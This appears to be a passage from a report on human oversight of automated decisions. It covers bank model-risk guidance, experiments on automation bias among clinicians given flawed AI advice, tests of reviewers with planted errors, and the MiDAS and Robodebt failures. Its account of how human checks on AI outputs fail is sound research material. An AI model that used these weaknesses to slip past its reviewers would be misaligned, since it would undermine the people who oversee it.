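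Developers should start by stating the model's purpose clearly, then test whether it works as intended, which may include checking the quality of its data. Validation, usually done before the model is first used, covers its design and assumptions and compares its outputs with actual outcomes. The bank should then monitor whether the model still performs well as products, customers and data change. It should also keep an inventory of its models, adequate documentation, and a record of who is responsible for what. The bank should validate a model even if a supplier built it.

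These practices would not necessarily reveal a missing feed. The guidance mentions data quality and inputs but doesn't specifically call for banks to reconcile monitored transactions with their source. UBS had tested data quality before launch but had not traced the data back to its source. However, validation can find such faults if it examines how the system is set up. Two of Coinbase's three faults were discovered during validation by an outside firm.

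Many monitoring scenarios may not count as models. The 2011 definition covered quantitative methods in general, while the new one covers only "complex" ones (Protiviti, 2026). It also excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. A rule that raises an alert after five cash deposits of $9,500 probably falls outside the new definition, unless perhaps the bank used statistical analysis to choose those numbers. A fraud score trained on past cases probably still counts as a model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the change is meant to reduce the number of systems the guidance covers.

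The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, also withdrew a 2021 statement on model risk in anti-money-laundering systems. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and isn't binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if the bank manages its models so poorly that it leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law. A bank therefore still has to make sure a simple rule works, even if the rule doesn't count as a model under the guidance.

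The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores alerts, but not an AI agent that investigates or closes them. The agencies say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for the excluded tools, and they plan to request information about banks' use of AI. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the agencies left these tools out because any fixed framework would soon be outdated, not necessarily because the tools need no governance.

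A bank can apply the same five tests to an AI agent, but the agent's settings include more than thresholds. If the supplier updates the language model, the agent may close different alerts even though nobody at the bank has changed anything. The bank therefore needs to record the approved model version and instructions, compare them with the live ones, and replay known cases after every update.

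## How well people review decisions a machine has already made

A bank's log can show that an employee opened a case before the money left, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake. Testing that requires cases with a known right answer, which banks seldom have. Even the six-minute median review time in *PixSim* is an assumption, because there was no public source for it. Most of the useful experiments come from medicine, where researchers can use cases with a confirmed diagnosis and deliberately give doctors wrong advice.

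### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person does nothing because the software gave no warning. In a commission error, she follows the software's advice although other evidence contradicts it. The experiments here mostly measure commission errors, because participants see every case.

Radiologists reading mammograms were much less accurate when the AI's rating was wrong, according to a study by Dratsch and colleagues described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). The study gave 27 radiologists 40 cases, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap comes from the help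 that correct advice gave, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. Some automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, so a bank employee asked to check a colleague's conclusion may defer to it too.

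Anchoring occurs when a number or answer that a person has already seen shifts their judgement towards it. A fraud officer may study a payment carefully and still rate it as more suspicious than she otherwise would because the screen shows a score of 74. To measure the effect, researchers need her judgement both with and without the score.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. The AI was a real model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

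A weighted average describes how far a person moves towards the advice:

Final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

The weight a pathologist gives the AI's estimate ranges from 0, if she ignores it, to 1, if she copies it. At 0.5, a pathologist who would have said 20% answers 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40%. When the researchers fitted separate weights for the experts' own earlier estimates and the AI's, they got 0.55 for the experts' and 0.44 for the AI's.

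Giving advice nearly half the weight can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually improves on both. The experts' average error did fall, from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. But one kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also counted how often experts followed the AI across that threshold. Experts corrected a wrong classification in 29 cases but abandoned a correct one in 38, so these decisions got worse overall even though the estimates improved on average. The pathologist who moved from 20% to 30% would be among the 38 if the true figure was 20%.

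The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 cases divided by the 560 assessments the experts made with AI. The rate must be higher among the cases where the AI was wrong. But some experts would have changed their answers on a second reading anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how many.

### Time pressure, rare errors and defaults

Half of the pathologists' images came with a ten-second countdown. The countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked without AI, and made them rely somewhat more on the AI's estimate when they had one. But they abandoned a correct classification 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Their errors in those cases averaged 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, though there were too few cases to rule out chance. A countdown also differs from the long queue that most reviewers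 face.

These experiments give the weakest support to falling vigilance, the loss of attention when errors are rare. The advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms. By contrast, in the earlier example of careful alert triage, software closed 9,000 alerts, 20 of which were reportable, so a person checking its closures would find one mistake in every 450. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about staff missing mistakes by models that are usually right. The worry is reasonable, but experiments with frequent errors can't show how many mistakes such staff would miss.

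A reviewer may also notice an error and leave it alone because the machine's outcome is already the default. If accepting the outcome takes one click and changing it takes a form, she has a reason to accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. The experiment tested the effect of effort, not of the default itself, but the two often occur together in a review queue. A clearer explanation of the score would not help a reviewer who already knows it is wrong.

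### Doctors with AI-written advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

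Blinded assessors gave physicians with error-free advice an average score of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the AI. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, physicians given flawed advice lost an average of about 28 points on each of those. Every participant had taken the course and could use the AI, so the trial can't show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

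*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of the advice matters. The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of answer from the language model GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, and GPT-4 itself made all the mistakes in the advice.

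| Form of the AI's advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 2.5 points, not significant | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

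Doctors did worst with the lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. A list of possible explanations for a suspicious payment might have the same effect on an investigator.

The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians detect the model's errors, but the figures support this only in comparison with the lists. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation, and each rate comes from only four to seven cases. The step-by-step answers were also right more often. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this, but not when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong. The language model alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

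### Professionals who disregard good advice

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject sound advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed in an earlier task.

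Some participants decided alone. Others received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, and neither had much influence. Even when the AI's overall grades differed by two points, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Yet participants who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men, even though they often disagreed with it and knew about its bias.

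Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that this was partly because they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), which presents the study for the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

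In 2019, Green and Chen studied how lay people used risk scores to make predictions about criminal defendants. The scores could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were poor at judging when a score was wrong and used the scores in racially biased ways.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) drew on this and other research to argue that oversight rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents, of which 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

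Green argues that people can't reliably provide the check that human-review policies depend on. Police in London judged live facial-recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. When American judges disagreed with risk scores, they frequently did so by detaining defendants whom the scores recommended for release. Explanations of a machine's recommendations often made people trust the wrong ones more.

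Green argues that the promise of human review makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that can't change any sentence has no purpose. If it can change sentences, the court needed to ask whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

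Green also gives an example of the blame-shifting that the EDPS warns about. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators because they had put the system into use.

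Green's evidence for the first part of the argument is stronger than for the second. *Loomis* and the Detroit case show officials using human judgement to defend questionable tools, but not that they would have given up the tools without that defence. His proposal is still reasonable. Before using an algorithm in an important decision, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide experimental evidence that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use. Green adds that good reviewers can't fix a system that is unjust even when it works, such as accurate facial recognition used for excessive surveillance.

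### Where review works better

Green acknowledges some contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse. The setting of an experiment also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas five of the nine used online workers with little knowledge of the task or stake in it. But expertise doesn't fully prevent automation bias, since the radiologists and physicians also followed wrong advice.

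*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) reports the experiment closest to compliance work, in which 14 analysts at two provincial securities regulators looked for companies that exaggerated their use of AI. Some analysts had only their standard tools, while others also received AI-generated reports with evidence about each claim. Those with the reports detected 28.3 percentage points more of the true cases and finished 43.1% faster, with no significant difference in false positives. The analysts particularly valued evidence for individual claims instead of a verdict on a whole document. The sample is very small, but the result supports giving reviewers evidence they can check.

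AI advice can also help far more often than it harms. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.5 in the first round. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in 0.6% of observations, including 0.2% in which they adopted its error.

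These gains show that AI can improve human decisions. Testing whether people can improve the AI's decisions requires a comparison with the AI working alone. In Spitzer's study, radiologists did better with step-by-step advice than without it, but still worse than GPT-4 alone.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for oversight: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either the person or the system could alone. A reviewer can be useful without meeting the third. A fraud officer who reliably phones the customer when the software breaks down meets the first, even if she adds little on an ordinary day. If she also overrides the software, however, the bank must count the correct decisions she reverses as well as the errors she catches.

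*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites two conditions besides the power to intervene and the knowledge to recognise a problem. A reviewer must be in control of her own actions, which an exhausted person may not be, and must be motivated to do the job properly.

### What the proposed remedies achieve

One remedy is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses more accurately after using a chatbot than they had before, although some of the gain may have come from looking at the case a second time. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which doctors benefited more from suggestions they saw before forming a hypothesis. A reviewer probably gains most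 from early advice when the machine is right, and from judging the case herself first when it is wrong.

If reviewers record their own judgements before seeing the machine's answer, an organisation can also count how often that answer improves or worsens them, as Rosbach and colleagues did. This takes more time, because reviewers have to work through each case without help. A bank could limit it to a random sample or to decisions that are hard to reverse.

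None of these experiments measured the effect of a second human reviewer. The closest test used other language models for the second check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating that three other language models gave each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

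The trial tested the two additions together, so it's unclear which one helped. The traffic light, like a check by one AI agent on another, is less useful if the models make the same mistake. A second human reviewer who reads her colleague's conclusion first has a similar weakness, because wrong advice misleads people even when they think a person wrote it.

Another approach is to hide the machine's answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias among clinicians but increased false negatives. A fraud team that hid low-confidence scores would need to check that its analysts didn't treat a missing score as a sign that a transaction was legitimate.

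The evidence for workload limits is indirect. Faas and colleagues gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses. Their comments describe how they found the work, not how many errors they missed. A bank could test a limit directly by giving randomly chosen analysts shorter queues and comparing how many known errors each group catches.

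Requiring written reasons could help or harm review, depending on when staff must give them. Green notes that Allegheny County required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This adds work only when staff disagree with the machine, and the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that extra work discourages corrections. Requiring a reason for agreement as well would remove the imbalance, but none of these experiments tested that, and Green lists written justification among the measures that still need evaluation. A requirement to cite one fact the software didn't use would at least be harder to satisfy with a stock sentence.

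### Why an override rate means little on its own

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 decisions that software has made, and each overrides 20 of them. The 2% rate could mean that the software is accurate or that the reviewers are passive. To find out, the bank plants 50 wrong decisions in each team's queue and prevents them from taking effect. It also has an expert check the 20 genuine overrides, of which 18 turn out to be correct in each team. (All the figures are invented.)

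| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine decisions overridden | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Genuine errors corrected | 18 | 18 |
| Planted errors caught | 41 of 50 (82%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Estimated genuine errors | 18 / 0.82 = 22 | 18 / 0.18 = 100 |
| Estimated genuine errors missed | 4 | 82 |

Team A has accurate software and attentive reviewers. Team B has software that is wrong about 10% of the time, and its reviewers miss most of the errors. Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate of Team B's catch rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 31%. That would put the number of genuine errors between about 60 and 180. Even the lowest figure is far above Team A's 22.

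The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as genuine ones. If the bank plants only obvious mistakes, it will overestimate how many genuine errors its staff catch. Planting too many at once can also distort the result, because Team A would see 72 errors instead of 22 and might become more alert. The bank should spread the planted errors over several months. It also needs to include decisions it knows are correct, since a team that overrode everything would catch every planted error.

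A high override rate is just as ambiguous. The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment often rejected the AI's advice, but earned no more than those who received no advice. Green notes that other regulators share the EDPS's concern about staff who nearly always agree with the software. If managers respond by setting a target for overrides, staff can meet it by changing decisions that were right.

Reviewers may also agree with the software after checking it thoroughly. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), police analysts used an AI that ranked offences the same person might have committed. They opened a separate table of behavioural evidence at least ten times in 12 of 16 sessions, and mouse-tracking showed that they frequently compared the AI's suggestions with the table. Records of what analysts looked at are better evidence of effort than an override rate, but an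 analyst can look at the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion.

Testing reviewers with planted errors works only where people agree on the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where a system's developer and the employer using it may have different ideas of fairness. A tester can plant an application that the software rejected because it misread a qualification, but she can't use this method to decide whether a reviewer should have overridden a ranking when the developer and employer disagree about whether it is fair.

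## Appeals and repair after the outcome has taken effect

When staff miss an error, the person it harms may be the first to notice. A claimant whose benefit has already stopped can appeal, and the official who reviews the case can reverse the outcome and restart the benefit. The agency can also compensate the claimant for what she lost in the meantime, and change the rule that caused the error so that it doesn't affect other people.

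An agency can refund everyone who complains and still apply the faulty rule, or correct the rule without repaying the people who already lost money under it.

### What a reviewer can restore

Suppose an agency wrongly stops a woman's £400 monthly benefit in March, and she wins her appeal in June. The agency can pay her the missing £1,200 with interest. If she took out a loan to cover the rent, it can refund the cost of the loan. But if her landlord evicted her in May, the ruling won't get her flat back.

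| Harm | What later review can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The sum itself, interest and costs she can prove | Opportunities she missed while short of cash |
| Time | Payment for the hours she spent on the appeal | The hours themselves |
| Reputation | The official record, and corrections sent to anyone who received the accusation | The trust of people who still believe it |
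| Safety | Protection or treatment from now on | An injury, illness or death that has already happened |

Most errors cause more than one of these harms. A false accusation of benefit fraud takes a person's money and damages their reputation, and the stress can make them ill. Refunding the money is the easiest part of the repair, so the amount refunded is a poor measure of the harm.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

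From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that the system ran without human backup and covered cases as far back as 2007. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large penalties had followed automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

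Michigan's state auditor found in 2016 that the unemployment agency had not given people accused of fraud adequate notice in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time (Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)).

The agency eventually re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The results, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are unusually useful because agencies normally hear about errors only from people who object. They also show that people had taken part in about a third of the cases:

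| | Software alone | Software, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings nobody appealed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Findings reversed | about 34,200 | about 9,900 |

Appeals had settled only 4,955 other cases, or 7% of the total. Even if claimants had won every one, appeals would have corrected fewer than 5,000 findings, while the review corrected about 44,000. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a figure of 93%, which came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

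A claimant could still owe money after a MiDAS fraud finding was reversed. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

The lower reversal rate in the cases investigators saw doesn't prove that they caught errors, since they may have received different kinds of case. In 72% of the reversals in this group, the agency had mistakenly averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, according to interim figures in its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Suppose a carpenter earned $6,500 in January and was out of work in February and March. Spread over 13 weeks, his wages come to $500 a week, so he appears to have been working while he claimed benefits. An investigator who accepted the averaging would have reached the same wrong answer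 as the software.

In another 15% of the reversals, staff contacted the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5%, the agency had received the information after the original decision but considered it only during the review.

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In the interim figures, it owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases. In the rest, the reversal cleared the person's name but returned no money, often because the agency had never collected the penalty.

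Claimants had also filed a class action in 2015. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency stopped the automatic findings. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, who would receive more than the full amount the agency had wrongly claimed from them, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The agency's review had covered 49,910 people's cases. A 2019 decision by the state's supreme court had reduced the number eligible, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

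### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its Department of Human Services had compared benefit recipients' reported earnings with tax records since 2004. Each year, the comparison revealed about 300,000 discrepancies, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the riskiest. Staff could legally require employers to provide wage records.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by the acting national ombudsman, describes the scheme, later called Robodebt, that replaced this process. Software sent letters about the discrepancies and calculated the debts. The department stopped asking employers for records and left recipients to find old payslips themselves. It expected to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17, 39 times as many as before.

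Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave a total for a much longer period. If a recipient didn't supply fortnightly figures, the software treated her income as equal in every fortnight of the period.

Take a casual worker who was on an employer's books all year. He earned A$26,000 between July and December, then had no shifts from January to June and claimed benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The calculation would go like this:

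1. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight.
2. It compares that with the zero he reported in each of the 13 fortnights when he received benefits.
3. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rate). The software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all.
4. If he never answers the letter, the software can add a 10% recovery fee, which brings the debt to A$6,435.

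A person who owes nothing would need to prove it with records from an employer they may have left years earlier, because the department was checking income back to 2010–11.

One woman in Glenn's investigation, Ms C, had worked for several employers while studying. One had closed, and another had archived its records. She was told she owed A$4,386.09 and asked for a reassessment on 2 November 2016. On 9 December a debt collector demanded immediate payment. In January an employee reassessed the case manually and cut the debt to A$507.55. By then Ms C had written to the minister that the stress had made her lose her job, which the reassessment couldn't restore.

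Automation and averaging were separate problems. From July 2015, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, and full automation began only in September 2016. During the manual phase, every recipient who responded spoke to a compliance officer, who could hear an explanation and help enter the right figures. Once the system was fully automated, many recipients dealt only with a website, and the first letters left out the compliance team's phone number. A compliance officer could have spotted Ms C's irregular shifts, but a debt based solely on an average would have had no legal basis even if a person had raised it.

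### Why the warnings didn't stop it

The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix operational problems. It could have replaced the averaging rule during the pause, but it mainly improved the letters and the website. That April, Glenn recommended many improvements but concluded that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. The scheme then resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman during the investigation.

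Individual appeals didn't stop Robodebt either. In the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) notes that a tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt. The government also had legal advice that averaging was unlawful. A recipient who won at the tribunal could escape her own debt, but the department kept averaging other people's incomes until November 2019.

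By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It found that the results were frequently inaccurate and inconsistent with social security law. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* explains that the commission also considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

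Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make appeals more useful to people who never file one. The Commission recommended that the agency that pays benefits identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the tribunal publish important first-instance decisions, so that other claimants and their lawyers can use them. A further recommendation was that staff generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, which would have protected Ms C from the debt collector.

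### Refunds for everyone, compensation for those who registered

After the scheme ended, the government cancelled all debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected on them. People didn't have to win an appeal first. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the scheme's cost to the government at A$565 million, although ministers had expected the package that included it to save A$1.7 billion.

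A first class-action settlement, in 2021, added A$112 million. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, which supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million: up to A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme.

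People who repaid money on an unlawful debt can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Anyone in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a larger payment but requires evidence. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if the debt materially contributed to that death. Beach wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering.

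People had to register by 6 March 2026 to receive compensation (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025), though the court later accepted registrations up to 15 May. About 125,000 people registered (Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*), 29% of those the government had unlawfully pursued. Some of the others may have forgotten about the debt or wanted nothing more to do with the government. The government can identify most of the people who qualify for A$1,750 from its own records, so it could arguably have checked their bank details and paid them without requiring registration.

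The law firm running the scheme expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some people will therefore have waited more than a decade.

### Four million insurance denials

Current figures on appeals are available for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose in place of the government's own health insurance. Insurers often require prior authorization, which means that they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the latest totals:

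| 2024 | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Decisions | 52.8 million |
| Full or partial denials | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Denials that patients or their doctors appealed | 11.5% |
| Appeals that fully or partly overturned the denial | 80.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives 9.3%, so appeals changed about 380,000 of the 4.1 million denials. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million.

KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied on appeal. An overturned denial therefore isn't necessarily an error by the insurer, but either way the patient may have waited longer for treatment.

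Appeal rates and success rates also vary widely among insurers. Patients appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS Health. Of the appeals filed, 51.0% succeeded at Kaiser and 95.5% at Centene. A low appeal rate could mean that an insurer refuses care for good reasons or that its patients find appealing difficult, and the published figures don't show which.

The figures also do not show how many denials came from software. KFF notes that insurers use artificial intelligence to review requests, but the data they must submit cover only the number of decisions, appeals and outcomes. Citing the 80.7% as an algorithm's error rate would therefore be wrong.

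### What the success rate of appeals leaves out

With rounder numbers, suppose that people appeal 10% of refusals and win 80% of those appeals. Appeals then correct 8% of all refusals. The other 90% could contain almost no errors or a great many, and the appeal figures are the same in both cases. For 1,000 refusals, assuming that every appeal reaches the right answer:

| Error rate among the 900 nobody appealed | Errors never corrected | All errors | Share corrected by appeals |
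|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 125 | 64% |
| 40% | 360 | 440 | 18% |
| 80% | 720 | 800 | 10% |

People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the success rate of appeals higher than the error rate among everyone else. But some people with the strongest cases may not appeal because they are ill, didn't understand the letter, or assume the computer is right. Michigan's auditor found that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal. When the agency checked the findings nobody had appealed, it upheld about 30%. The error rate among those findings was therefore lower than the appeals suggested, but still about 70%. Without a similar check, or the random samples banks can take, an insurer or agency can't assume that its appeal results are as close to the error rate in its other decisions.

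Complaint counts can be even more misleading. By the end of February 2017, the Australian department had received fewer than one complaint about Robodebt for every 100 letters it had sent. Glenn suggested that many people had resolved their problems through reassessment without formally complaining. Nobody could have told from the low complaint rate that the whole method was unlawful.

### How the harm adds up

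The number of wrong decisions depends on how fast a system decides, how often it is wrong and how long it runs before someone stops it:

Wrong decisions = decisions per year × error rate × years until the system stops

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of decisions are wrong. A fault that lasts three years would produce 6,000 wrong decisions at the old Australian pace of 20,000 cases a year, and 234,900 at the faster pace of 783,000. The department would have to stop the faster system within 28 days of the fault starting to keep the total at 6,000.

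Appeals are often too slow for that. If the first one takes three months to decide, the faster system handles another 196,000 cases in the meantime. The harm continues until somebody acts on the ruling. Public criticism of Robodebt was widespread by the end of 2016, but the averaging went on for almost three more years.

Each victim also waits longer when a fault lasts longer. If errors occur at a steady rate and the agency repairs them all on the day it stops the system, the average victim waits half the time the fault lasted. In the example, 234,900 people would wait an average of 18 months, or about 352,000 years combined. Detecting the fault early and stopping the system after 18 months instead of three years would halve both the number of victims and their average wait, which would cut the combined wait by three-quarters.

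### Who does the work

Later review lets most applicants get an answer at once and lets officials spend their time on disputed decisions. Appeals also bring in facts that no earlier reviewer had, because claimants know things about their lives that aren't in the file. The Michigan agency said hearings often produced new evidence.

But appeals can look cheaper than they are. Take an agency that makes 100,000 decisions, refuses 8,000 people and receives 800 appeals. The times here are also invented:

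| Method | Staff hours | Claimants' hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check every decision first, at 10 minutes each | 16,667 | 0 |
| Check only refusals first, at 10 minutes each | 1,333 | 0 |
| Hear appeals, at 1 hour each for staff and 10 for the claimant | 800 | 8,000 |

Reviewing refusals only on appeal saves the agency 533 hours compared with checking every refusal, but it takes 8,000 hours of claimants' time and leaves 7,200 refusals that nobody has reviewed. An agency can check refusals before they take effect and still send approvals immediately, so the speed of automatic approvals doesn't by itself justify automatic refusals. The check would miss some errors, so claimants would still need a right to appeal.

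The outcome of a review also depends on who must supply the evidence. When Michigan reviewed the findings that relied on averaged wages, it reversed them unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, so missing records counted in the claimant's favour. Under Robodebt, the debt stood unless the recipient supplied the same kind of breakdown.

### When to correct a whole batch

Individual appeals suit cases that depend on their own facts, such as whether a claimant meant to deceive, but they are a poor way to correct a faulty rule that affects thousands of people. If an agency can search its records for every decision that relied on the rule, it can correct them all, including those that went unappealed because the person never opened the decision letter.

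A pause is usually the right first step because it requires much less evidence than a reversal. The agency stops making new decisions under the rule and stops collecting money under past decisions. If the rule turns out to be sound, the agency can resume, having lost only time. It could set a trigger in advance, such as suspending a type of automatic fraud finding when claimants win more than half of the first 20 appeals against it. MiDAS would almost certainly have met that condition. Because appeals arrive slowly, the agency should also review a random sample of its decisions and let those results trigger a pause.

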